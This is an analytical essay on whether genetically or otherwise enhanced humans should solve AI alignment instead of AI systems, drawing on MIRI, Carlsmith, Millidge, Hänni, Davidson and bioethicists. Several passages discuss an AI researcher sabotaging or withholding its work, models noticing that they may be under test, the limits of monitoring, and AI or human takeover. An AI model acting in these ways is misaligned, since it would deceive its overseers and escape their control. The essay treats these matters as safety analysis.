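MIRI thinks that people could solve alignment in principle, but that the problem is far beyond today's researchers, who also can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. Alchemists often believed they had learned how to turn lead into gold, and they couldn't tell from their own thinking that they were wrong. People usually discover such mistakes without much harm. A mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone, so the first serious attempt would have to work.

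MIRI therefore wants researchers who know when they are right. Its example is Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about very little evidence. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalizing, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would need to be capable enough to design a safe superintelligence, but not superintelligent themselves. Since their brains would be much like everyone else's, MIRI expects them to keep ordinary human motives, though it accepts that such a group might try to seize power.

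Einstein's career gives this idea mixed support. In 1913 he published a mistaken theory of gravity and defended it for about two years. He abandoned it partly because it predicted less than half of a known drift in Mercury's orbit. Even Einstein needed a measurement to check his theory against, and alignment researchers may not have one until somebody builds a superintelligence. Isaac Newton's intelligence didn't stop him from writing about a million words on alchemy. MIRI can reply that this is why it wants people smarter than Einstein and Newton, but nobody has ever met such a person, so we can only guess that they would have good judgment. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and colleagues concluded in 2013 that intelligence does little to protect people from favoring evidence for their own side.

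Smarter people could also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another MIRI page, suggests they might design better treaties and institutions. If they also sped up medicine and other sciences, there would be less reason to rush to build superhuman AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen adds several arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is "human intelligence amplification" and X-risk is "existential risk"). One is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, someone who wants to build AGI and doesn't care whether it is safe can learn from hundreds of failures, but someone who needs the first AGI to be safe can't, and has to rely on thinking. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects extra intelligence to help careful people more than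 reckless ones.

He also expects smarter AI developers to see the danger and stop. The evidence so far is discouraging. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI. Yet Anthropic and its competitors continue to build more capable models. People who understand a danger can still contribute to it if they expect others to go ahead without them. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's essays points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and hardly any of them work on the risks of AI.

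### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is that making people more intelligent would probably reduce existential risk, because making them less intelligent would not, and it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the safest level.

He takes the method from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which addresses people who expect enhancement to have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also object to lowering everyone's intelligence, so they must believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a point from which any small change makes things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so they need to explain why the current level of intelligence is one.

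Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations. Evolution may have found the best level, the disruption of changing it may outweigh the benefits, the risks may outweigh the possible gains, or people may have no moral reason to create others who would have better lives. They argue that none succeeds for intelligence. For example, brains evolved in conditions very different from today's, and the work of rewriting school courses would be temporary, while the benefits would last.

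They add a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would accept the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. If people wouldn't add more poison to prevent this, they apparently think the higher level is better. Similarly, governments banned leaded gasoline partly because lead damages children's brains, and nobody proposes bringing it back to slow down AI research.

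The two tests give good reason to think that more intelligence would be good overall, but much less reason to think it would reduce the risk from AI. Someone could reject Benson-Tilsen's first step, believing that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI because it would take longer to build any. That person could still, without contradiction, oppose lowering intelligence, for example by putting lead back into gasoline, because of all the other harm it would do.

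Risk from AI may also rise with intelligence and then fall. A species that can't build AGI is safe from AGI of its own making. One that can build AGI but not control it is in great danger, and one that can do both may be safe again. People seem to be near the middle stage, and the reversal test can't show whether more intelligence would raise or lower the risk from there. Five extra IQ points for everyone might raise it, while 50 extra points for some people might lower it.

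Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Their poison example also involves a mild change that affects everybody. Schools, laws and professions could probably adapt to such a change more easily than to a small group of people with abilities nobody had seen before.

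### How smarter people could increase the danger

Benson-Tilsen has also made the case against his own work. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists every reason he could think of that enhancement might make AI more dangerous. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause. He assumes enhancement would be open to anyone who wanted it, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be largely impractical and ethically fraught.

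His main worry about MIRI's plan is that enhanced people would speed up the AI research that a ban is least able to stop. He distinguishes Red research, in which companies use huge training runs to scale up ideas that already work, from Blue research, the search for new ideas. A ban on frontier AI would mainly stop Red research, because regulators can find a large data center by its chips and electricity use. Blue research is harder to detect because a researcher can do it with a notebook and an ordinary computer. It also depends most on difficult thinking, so smarter people would speed it up most.

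Smarter people would probably do less to speed up regulation. Somebody has to explain the danger to voters and lawmakers, most of whom would not be enhanced and would still need time to think about it and negotiate. Benson-Tilsen expects researchers could get far enough ahead of regulators to escape control altogether, much as people evade taxes.

Alignment research might also benefit less from extra intelligence than AI development would. AI developers can try an idea, see whether the system improves, and combine the idea with other people's, so thousands of them can work usefully at once. Alignment researchers have to understand why earlier approaches fail before looking for a better one, and they can't properly test many of their ideas until AGI exists. Good alignment work also takes patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. Adding many fairly smart people might therefore speed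 up AI development a lot but hardly help alignment, which needs a few extraordinary people.

Suppose AGI would take another 30 years and alignment 60. If enhanced people double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 15 years and alignment takes 30, so alignment still comes too late. To finish alignment first, they would have to speed it up more than twice as much as they speed up AI. If they made alignment research four times faster and AI development only 1.5 times faster, they would finish alignment in 15 years, five years before AGI.

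But AI companies could recruit enhanced people too, and pay would push them toward work on AI capabilities. Many talented people already do that work despite years of warnings. Benson-Tilsen replies in his first essay that a society that directs its smartest people into dangerous work has a deep problem, which will take more intelligence to solve. His reply is reassuring only if enhanced people work on that problem.

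Benson-Tilsen's views on timing make this objection harder to answer. He thinks AGI may be decades away because researchers still lack some essential ideas. If he is right, enhanced children may have time to grow up, but they would also be unusually good at finding the missing ideas. If developers already have the ideas they need, enhanced people would add less to the danger but would probably arrive too late to help.

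The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a similar worry about technology in general. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they explain that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

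Scientific progress gives more people the means to cause enormous harm, and smarter scientists would make progress faster. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy civilization. If a thousand people can build the weapon, the chance that any of them would use it is about one in 1,000. If ten million people can build it, about ten of them would use it.

*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) disputes the claim that harming is easier than helping. Its best-known example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare and exist only when somebody else has created a threat. Vaccines are a better example for Harris because they can protect people permanently. Persson and Savulescu answer that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide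 campaign, while releasing the virus in major airports could start an epidemic much more quickly.

Persson and Savulescu argue that scientists may need cognitive enhancement to discover in time how to make people more moral by biological means. They therefore deny wanting to postpone cognitive enhancement until those methods are found, as Harris thought they did. Fenton had already argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that faster science could make dramatic moral enhancement possible. Persson and Savulescu's argument is thus a reason to pursue both kinds of enhancement, and to worry if intelligence rises much sooner than morality does.

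### Using AI to do the research instead

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers to get the extra researchers from AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he proposes building AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. These systems need not be superintelligent, so they should be easier to make safe. Many copies could then work at high speed on the harder problem of making a superintelligence safe.

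People would have to tell whether the AI's research was good. Carlsmith finds this easiest when the aim is to improve a number, as in much work on AI capabilities. It is harder but still manageable in ordinary science, where researchers can run experiments or check proofs. It is hardest for conceptual questions, where people can only judge an argument by thinking about it. Alignment research includes many questions of the last two kinds. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. An AI with its own aims might also sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas.

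The plan could fail even if the AI systems were trying to help. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the systems would make systematic mistakes on tasks without clear standards, and that people would fail to notice. The result could be a convincing safety assessment that was catastrophically wrong. Lean could check every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no such program can check a general argument that a future AI will be safe.

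MIRI rejects the plan to have AI solve alignment because it thinks an AI able to do so would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Carlsmith accepts that ordinary people and AI researchers may both fall short of solving it. In that case, he would either never build superintelligence or turn to "enhanced human labor". Enhanced people might have human-like values by default, while developers would have to work out how to give such values to an AI. He supports ethical and cautious work on enhancement but thinks it is unwise to rely on it, because that would probably require holding AI back for a long time.

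Enhanced researchers' work would still need checking, but if nobody else could understand their solution, everyone else would have to trust them. People may trust these researchers' motives more than an AI's, but honest researchers can still be wrong, as MIRI fears about today's researchers. Separate teams could check one another's work and might catch many errors, but not an error that all the teams shared.

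The two plans can support each other to some extent. AI systems can already help with experiments, decades before any enhanced child could. Carlsmith suggests that even if these systems never solve alignment, they might produce evidence of how dangerous AI is. That evidence could help persuade governments to hold AI back long enough to try something else.

### How long would enhancement take?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates that making genetic enhancement work on a large scale would take 15 to 30 years. His version would use eggs and sperm grown from other cells, heavy selection and editing of embryos, and artificial wombs. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and begin making important contributions, since most historical geniuses, even prodigies, began theirs in their twenties. He adds some years for solving particular problems, which brings the total to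 at least 40 to 50 years.

With enough money, the program could be very large. Millidge assumes a cost of $100,000 per child, roughly the price of IVF and surrogacy today. A trillion dollars a year, about what companies spend on AI data centers, would then pay for ten million enhanced people a year, nearly three times the number of births in the United States. He admits the cost is an extremely rough guess. Selecting among thousands or millions of embryos would raise the cost, while automation and artificial wombs could lower it. His figure also leaves out the cost of raising the children.

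Solving alignment would take far fewer people. If 500 researchers were enough, and one enhanced child in 1,000 became one of them, the program would need 500,000 children and cost $50 billion. The assumed success rate is deliberately low. In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement has to reach many people because qualities such as wisdom, creativity and persistence are probably harder to increase than intelligence. Some of the children would have to acquire these qualities by chance.

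A smaller program could also start sooner, since ordinary mothers or surrogates could carry the children. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. He allows another 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, so the first enhanced people could start work in 20 to 30 years. But that schedule leaves no time to see how a first group turns out before creating the next. Another commenter would wait for a slightly modified generation to grow up healthy before trying larger changes, and guesses that the whole process would take about 50 years.

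### What is it worth to finish ten years sooner?

Many people expect AGI well before any of these dates. Benson-Tilsen argues in *FAQ* that enhancement would be worth speeding up even if it would probably come too late. Suppose that in each year there is a 5 percent chance that AGI arrives, if it has not arrived already. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is then 0.95^40, or 12.9 percent, and the chance of reaching year 50 is 0.95^50, or 7.7 percent. If enhanced people could make humanity safe in year 40 instead of year 50, they would prevent a catastrophe in the cases where AGI would have arrived between those dates:

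0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.052

That is a gain of about 5 percentage points. At a yearly chance of 10 percent, the gain is about 1 point. The table shows other cases.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Half of cases arrive within | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain from finishing ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 3% | 23 years | 29.6% | 21.8% | 7.8 |
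| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and this helps Benson-Tilsen's case. If someone is 80 percent confident that the yearly chance is 20 percent, and 20 percent confident that it is 3 percent, finishing ten years sooner would still be worth about 1.6 points to them, nearly all of it from the possibility that AGI comes late. Enhancement can therefore be worth pursuing even for people who think it will probably be too late.

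The calculation assumes that everyone dies if AGI arrives first, and that enhanced people are certain to succeed if they have time. If each of these had a one in five chance instead, the gain at a yearly chance of 5 percent would fall from 5.2 points to about 0.2. With eight billion people at risk, that would still save about 16 million lives on average. But a program would have to finish ten years sooner to achieve this, and nobody knows how much money that would take.

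Benson-Tilsen's calculation also leaves out the possibility that enhanced people would bring AGI closer. Suppose ordinary researchers would solve alignment in year 50, but enhanced people start work in year 30 and solve it in year 40. If some of the enhanced people join AI companies and raise the yearly chance of AGI from 5 percent to just under 10 percent during those ten years, the benefit disappears, because ten years at the higher risk carry the same total chance of AGI as 20 years at the lower one.

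### Forecasts and pauses

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). If the chance were the same every year, these dates would imply about 3 percent a year. At that rate, enhanced people would have about a 30 percent chance of arriving before such AI if they were ready in 40 years, and about a 47 percent chance if they were ready in 25.

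AGI could arrive sooner than this. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and an AI might become dangerous before it can outperform people in every such occupation. MIRI worries about dates such as 2028 and 2032, and Millidge calls a ten-year timeline for AI long.

*FAQ* disputes confident predictions that AGI is near. It argues that AI systems get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written, and that they still learn from far more data than people need. It also argues that the most important AI research would not speed up much, because writing code isn't what limits it. The point about data still holds, but the point about imitation has looked weaker since November, because Claude had no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy.

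In Benson-Tilsen's calculation, completely stopping AI progress for a year helps exactly as much as having enhanced people ready a year sooner. Voluntary pauses have so far achieved much less. Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace in September 2026, and Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune that AI companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Giving enhanced children an extra ten years would take more than 1,200 three-day delays.

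A binding international ban could achieve far more than finishing the biology ten years sooner. If it reduced the yearly chance of AGI from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 13 to 67 percent, which is about ten times the gain from the faster biology. MIRI therefore wants the ban first, and invites even people who dislike enhancement to support it.

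A long ban would also give ordinary researchers another 40 years to work on alignment. If they succeeded, nobody would need enhanced people to solve it. MIRI doubts they would, but the field is young and still small. *FAQ* argues that one more person could make a greater difference to enhancement, comparing the 3,000th person working on AI safety with the third working on speeding up enhancement.

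### Could AI speed up the biology?

MIRI suggests in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that AI built specifically for biotechnology might speed up the work. A ban could still allow narrow systems like AlphaFold. Such systems might help predict which genetic variants cause differences in intelligence, or how to turn a stem cell into a healthy egg.

AI can't make children grow up faster. If the research would take 20 years and the children another 20 to grow up, AI that made the research five times faster would cut the total from 40 years to 24. Even instant research would leave a wait of 20 years. Some of the research would also be hard to speed up, because cells take time to divide and a monkey takes several years to mature.

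Methods for adults could benefit more from AI because they don't require that wait. But *FAQ* points out that people might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking after a treatment, so each experiment could still be slow. Carlsmith considers whole brain emulation the only kind of enhanced human labor that could work at high speed and expand quickly, and he suggests using AI to develop it. However, partial success with emulation could also speed up AI development.

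Millidge thinks there are few situations in which genetic enhancement would transform the world before AI did. If neuroscientists understood the brain well enough to monitor and correct enhanced people's thinking, they could probably use the same knowledge to build AGI. Using AI to speed up the biology raises a similar problem. A program that predicts the effect of a gene is unlikely to become a superintelligence, but one that could plan and carry out 20 years of biological research in four would be close to the kind of AI that the ban was supposed to prevent.

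## Would enhanced humans be safer to trust with the future than AI?

Under MIRI's plan, a few hundred enhanced people would design a superintelligence, so the outcome would depend heavily on what those people wanted. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses this worry, claiming that superhuman minds designed much like the human brain would avoid the alignment problem entirely.

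Millidge thinks this is badly wrong, and argued in November 2025 that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Kaarel Hänni replied in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* (2026) that for at least the next hundred years, people should make themselves more capable instead of building AI smarter than they are. Hänni lists only the advantages of improving humans. He accepts that building AI has advantages too, and doesn't claim to have weighed the two against each other.

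### Why people might be harder to align than machines

Millidge points out that people want power, pleasure and status for themselves, and that clever sociopaths can behave well for years while they plan a betrayal. Wealth and power often corrupt people who started out decent. AI researchers fear that machines might develop these traits, which some people are already known to have.

Developers also have tools for AI that nobody has for people. They can record a model's written reasoning and internal signals without the model noticing, whereas someone in a brain scanner knows about the scan. They choose what the model learns from, and if it develops a bad trait, they can restore an earlier version and train it again. They can also copy a version that turns out well. Nobody can pause, restore or copy a person, so each enhanced child would be a new chance for something to go wrong. Children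 may also reject what adults tell them, as when a teenager recognizes propaganda and concludes the opposite.

Genetic engineers would have to predict how thousands of variants affect a child's character, using data from people with ordinary genomes. Testing a prediction would take about 20 years. If a tenth of one generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, Millidge sees no decent way to correct the mistake, since the options include execution, permanent imprisonment and brainwashing.

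The obvious argument for trusting enhanced people more is that they would at least have human values. Millidge answers that the values most worth passing on, such as fairness to strangers, are largely cultural. People teach them through language, so a language model can learn them too, while the drives people are born with include the selfish ones. Present models have learned a lot about morality. But a con artist can know what other people value without sharing those values, so this part of Millidge's case depends on whether training gives a model these values or only knowledge of them.

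### What people would keep

Hänni compares three ways for someone to become smarter. They could take a course in linear algebra, have gene therapy that changes one variant, or train a new mind and let it replace them. Only the last would leave them out of the future they were trying to improve. For humanity, he thinks enhancement would be like the course or the therapy, and building superhuman AI would be like the replacement. Enhanced people would grow up in families, join existing institutions and carry on with the same sciences and arts.

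Enhanced humans would also arrive slowly enough for others to think about each step. If a generation takes 25 years, a country with elections every four years gets about six chances to change its policy before the next generation grows up. If METR's latest trend continues, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double about 13 times between two elections. Enhancement would also run into limits on brain size and the number of useful variants in the gene pool, though nobody knows how soon.

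Ordinary people would probably keep their jobs for longer alongside enhanced humans than alongside AI. A brilliant chemist who is also better at accounts than any accountant should still hire one, because each hour spent on accounts is an hour lost to chemistry. An AI company doesn't have to choose, because it can run another copy of its AI, perhaps for less than the accountant spends on food. Enhanced people would also need the same air, water and climate as everybody else, and many would have ordinary parents to protect. Hänni expects that a law against cheating the parents of an "IVF einstein" out of their property would protect the Amish too.

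Most of these advantages come from enhancement being slow and limited, and have little to do with whether enhanced people are good, so they would shrink if enhancement worked as well as advocates of strong amplification hope. They also depend on the ban on AGI that Hänni wants, because an enhanced chemist with access to AGI would no longer need the accountant.

Hänni adds that if enhanced people killed everyone else, that would be very bad, but the result would "still be a human future", which he considers important. People who mainly want themselves and their children to survive will find little comfort in that.

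### Do similar minds have similar values?

Hänni's argument about values assumes that humanity's present values are pretty good and that a mind's values change fairly smoothly as its construction changes, so that a slightly different humanity would have slightly different values. In his archery analogy, people drew the target of good values around the place where their own arrow had landed, so the best way to hit it again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way.

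Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful mind with goals only slightly different from ours could create a nearly worthless future. Goals that lead to the same actions in everyday situations can lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them to the extreme. Carlsmith points out in "An even deeper atheism" (2024) that this argument also applies to other people. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, would both give to charity today. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it of life. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can't trust anyone but yourself, or even your future self if a moving book changes your values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would use great power far better than an AI with alien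 goals would.

This leaves Hänni with a difficulty. If small differences in values would ruin the future, enhanced people are dangerous too, and if they wouldn't, an AI with roughly human values might be good enough. He can still argue that enhanced people would differ from us less than an AI would. That seems likely for someone with an IQ of 150, but less clear for people whose ancestors have modified themselves for a thousand years, because small changes add up. If each generation kept 95 percent of what the previous one valued, the fourteenth would have less than half of the original values.

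A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* questions whether sharing the world with powerful beings who have other values is bad for us. The commenter argues that if it were, population growth would be bad for us too, and doubts that anyone would be better off with 800 million people on Earth instead of eight billion. This is a fair point about newcomers with ordinary abilities, but it isn't reassuring about beings who could outwit every court and government.

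### Could self-improvement go on forever?

Hänni suggests that improving oneself may remain better than creating a new kind of mind, perhaps forever. Enhancement would then be a permanent alternative to superhuman AI, whereas MIRI wants it as preparation for building such AI safely.

In a note titled *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Hänni, posting as kh, considers the objection that people who had spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings" would seem as strange to us as aliens, so we have no reason to prefer them. He answers that they would have become strange through decisions that made sense when they made them, and that some of our projects, such as research and friendship, would continue in their world. That world might look pointless to us, as a video of a mathematician at work might to a child. To judge it properly, we would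 have to work through the decisions in order and become wise enough to understand them.

Millidge observes that many past societies would regard our values as a serious decline. He thinks people who call every human change progress, and every change in an AI's values an error, are assuming what they need to prove. Hänni does distinguish changes that people think through and endorse from changes that merely happen to them, and he doesn't claim that all human changes are the first kind. But enhancement could produce many changes that people never endorsed. Parents who wanted their children to win at school and work might select for competitiveness, for example, and make everyone's grandchildren more ruthless without anyone wanting that.

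A permanent human path might also come to resemble the AI path. Hänni expects people to become increasingly artificial, and emulations would be a natural step. But people running as software could copy themselves, think much faster and live without air or food. That would remove most of the reasons to expect enhanced people to change slowly and to keep needing ordinary people.

### Are more intelligent people better behaved?

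The best data on intelligence and conduct concern violence. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the army test scores of 700,514 Swedish men to their criminal records. Across the whole range of scores, men who scored higher had fewer convictions for violence. The association was about half as strong between full brothers, partly because family background explains some of it and partly because of errors in the test. Among the full brothers, 6.6 percent had a violent conviction. For a man with that risk, a score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a risk of about 3 percent based on the association among all the men, or about 4.4 percent based on the comparison between brothers.

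Studies disagree on whether more intelligent people care more about others. GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less* describes research by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates on 1,320 British adults. Those with higher cognitive ability put less weight on all six moral values in a questionnaire, including care and equality. The study relied on self-reports and can't show what caused the difference, according to PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. By contrast, *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a survey of more than 15,000 Australians in which more intelligent people were more likely to value benevolence and the welfare of everyone.

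People's behavior in experiments is more encouraging. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites an analysis of a game in which each player can gain by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher for every 100 points on a college's average SAT score. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that studies generally find only a weak association between intelligence and psychopathy. But *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, a study of 24,140 British adults, found that the association between intelligence and trust in other people varied with how disadvantaged the adults had been as children.

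So within the ordinary range, intelligence doesn't appear to make people worse and may make them slightly better. But we can't infer much from this about someone with an IQ of 205, because the top of the Swedish test's nine grades included everyone above an IQ of about 126. If the overall trend continued for seven standard deviations, a man's risk of a violent conviction would fall from 6.6 percent to about one in 64,000, which isn't a credible estimate. A brilliant person who wanted to do harm would also have little need for violence, and might not get caught.

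*Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* (Fries, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 percent on an intelligence test. The members scored between 0.28 and 0.73 standard deviations above three comparison groups on "honesty-humility", the tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them. But they were club members who volunteered and rated their own personalities, and few had the kind of power that Millidge thinks corrupts people.

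### One bad person or one bad model

Millidge considers the variety among people a disadvantage, because each enhanced person has to turn out well. A commenter on Hänni's list sees it as a safeguard, because if 1 percent of enhanced people were psychopaths, the other 99 percent could deal with them. The commenter would be happy to leave the future to about ten enhanced clones of themselves, perhaps with different genetic edits so the clones wouldn't all share the same flaw.

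If enhanced people and an AI model each had a 10 percent chance of having dangerous values, ten enhanced people would each carry a separate risk, while ten copies of the model would all share the same one.

| | Ten people | Ten copies of one AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is dangerous | 65% | 10% |
| More than half are dangerous | 0.015% | 10% |

The people would be far safer than the copies if it took a majority to cause a catastrophe, but less safe if one individual could cause it alone. Hänni's case is therefore strongest when no single person can do too much damage, a condition that Persson and Savulescu expect scientific progress to remove.

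The figures for people also assume that one person's faults are independent of another's. If children were selected with the same genetic score, any mistake in the score would affect all of them. If it happened to favor ruthlessness, it would do so across a whole generation.

Developers can test a model before they copy it, and if the tests worked, the 10 percent could fall a long way. In 2026, tools for reading a model's internal activity became useful for monitoring, but they weren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and the strongest models often identified their situation as a possible test. Developers therefore have more evidence about an AI's workings than anyone has about a person's thoughts, but not yet enough to establish what the AI would do with real power. They can also restore an earlier version, but that helps only when somebody has noticed the problem.

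### If somebody does seize power

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) leans toward thinking that if the safeguards failed, AI would be a less bad ruler than a human, though he calls the piece a rough note. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for being selfish when they can get away with it, while developers reward models for being helpful and kind. He also thinks people are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful.

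Davidson's argument is about the people and AIs that would seize power, who aren't average. Suppose people's values average 0 on some scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 1, while AI's values average 1 but are much less certain, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that any person or AI scoring below −2 seizes power if they can. The average AI is then better than the average person, but the AIs that seize power are worse than the people who do, averaging about −3.6 compared with about −2.4.

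Davidson thinks this picture is too hard on AI, because the decision to seize power depends more on respect for laws and other people's freedom than on how good someone's aims are. An AI with excellent aims could still not accept that it should wait for permission. But he also expects companies to train future models mostly on automated tasks, which reward success more than kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* had considered the question with others, who together concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

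A takeover by one person also differs from Hänni's future, in which enhanced people grow up in many countries and nobody rules the rest.

### Who would get enhancement first?

Rich parents would probably have the first highly enhanced children. Those children could later use their success to pay for even better enhancement for their own children, and the gap between their families and everyone else could become permanent.

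A commenter on Hänni's list, who has studied the technology, thinks enhancement is unlikely to divide people into two castes for at least a few generations. People would adopt it slowly and in public view, which would give governments time to respond. Some parents would select only against disease, and some would want a small increase in intelligence. Selection can also act on only some of the genetic influences on IQ, so the rest of the variation would remain. The result should be a continuum of abilities.

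The commenter admits that this argument may need numbers. If enhancement added 15 IQ points on average and left the spread unchanged, a random unenhanced person would outscore a random enhanced one about 24 percent of the time, so the two groups would form a continuum. If it added 50 points, the figure would be about 1 percent, and the groups would hardly overlap. Slow adoption would still help, because people with intermediate gains would fill part of the gap.

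Price matters less if the commenter is right that strong selection could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo. That estimate is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet, and it assumes sensible regulation and no monopolies. At those prices, the United States could provide enhancement for all of its roughly 3.6 million births a year for $18 billion to $90 billion, plus the cost of IVF. The country spends about ten times the higher figure on public schools. The commenter favors government vouchers that parents could spend on any genetic choice, so that officials wouldn't decide which traits were desirable. Another participant half-jokingly proposes a lottery while supply is limited.

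Public funding wouldn't help people who were already adults or whose parents refused. Someone born ten years before the program began might spend a whole career competing with people with a 50-point advantage.

### Would unenhanced people count for less?

Nicholas Agar doubts radical enhancement partly because of what the enhanced person would lose, but he also worries about people who aren't enhanced. The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, so everyone who reaches it has the same moral status, however clever they are. Agar (2012) disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* Many philosophers say people matter more than mice because of their mental capacities, and Agar thinks much greater capacities could create "post-persons" with a still higher status.

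Most people accept experiments that kill mice to develop medicines for humans. If post-persons existed, they might be justified in using ordinary people in the same way. Agar concludes that creating them would be wrong, because ordinary people would become easier to sacrifice and would get nothing to make up for it.

Thomas Douglas replies in *The harms of status enhancement could be compensated or outweighed* that the good lives of post-persons might outweigh this harm. Ordinary people would also escape the danger if they could become post-persons themselves. Persson objects in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) that Agar's argument favors ordinary persons.

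These replies may show that creating post-persons wouldn't be wrong overall, but they offer little protection to an ordinary person who doesn't become one. A better reason to doubt Agar's argument is that people don't usually rank each other by intelligence. A hospital allocating a kidney doesn't favor a physicist over a janitor for being smarter, and it's unclear why a larger difference in intelligence should change that. However, enhanced people might believe they had a higher status even if they didn't, as aristocrats often have without any enhancement. Ordinary people's safety would then depend on the law and on having enough power to enforce it.

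### Power through people and power through AI

On this last point, AI looks more dangerous than enhancement. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to carry out orders. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson explained how AI could let very small groups seize power, in part by replacing these soldiers and officials. Whoever controlled the AI systems could add a million loyal workers as fast as they could obtain the chips to run them.

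Enhanced people would be hard to use for this because they would take two decades to grow up, belong to different families and have opinions of their own. Hänni also thinks monopolies are more natural in AI, where one company's lead in self-improving systems could decide everything.

Gradual disempowerment could also weaken people's protections without a coup. In the Future of Life Institute's *How humans could lose power without an AI takeover*, David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode. Enhanced people would have more reason to preserve those rights than AIs would, because they and their unenhanced relatives would own property.

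Still, growing up in different families doesn't guarantee that people will share power widely. Graduates of a few universities already hold many of the top positions in some countries. A government could also run an enhancement program and select for loyalty, though it would have to wait 20 years to find out whether it had succeeded. The worst case may be a small enhanced elite that also controls the most capable AI.

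### Could people become more moral?

If enhanced people might misuse their abilities, one response is to enhance their morality too. Persson and Savulescu hope that drugs or genetic methods could one day strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Drug experiments show how hard it is to say what counts as an improvement. In a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, people who took the antidepressant citalopram were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to harm the innocent would call that progress, but a utilitarian might not. The same year, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that the hormone oxytocin made men more cooperative toward their own group and more willing to act against a rival group that seemed threatening.

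Increasing people's empathy may not be enough either. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) found that reasoning and empathy were both generally associated with helping people fairly and effectively, although many of the associations were weak. This suggests that cognitive enhancement might bring some moral improvement, but the study didn't test enhancement.

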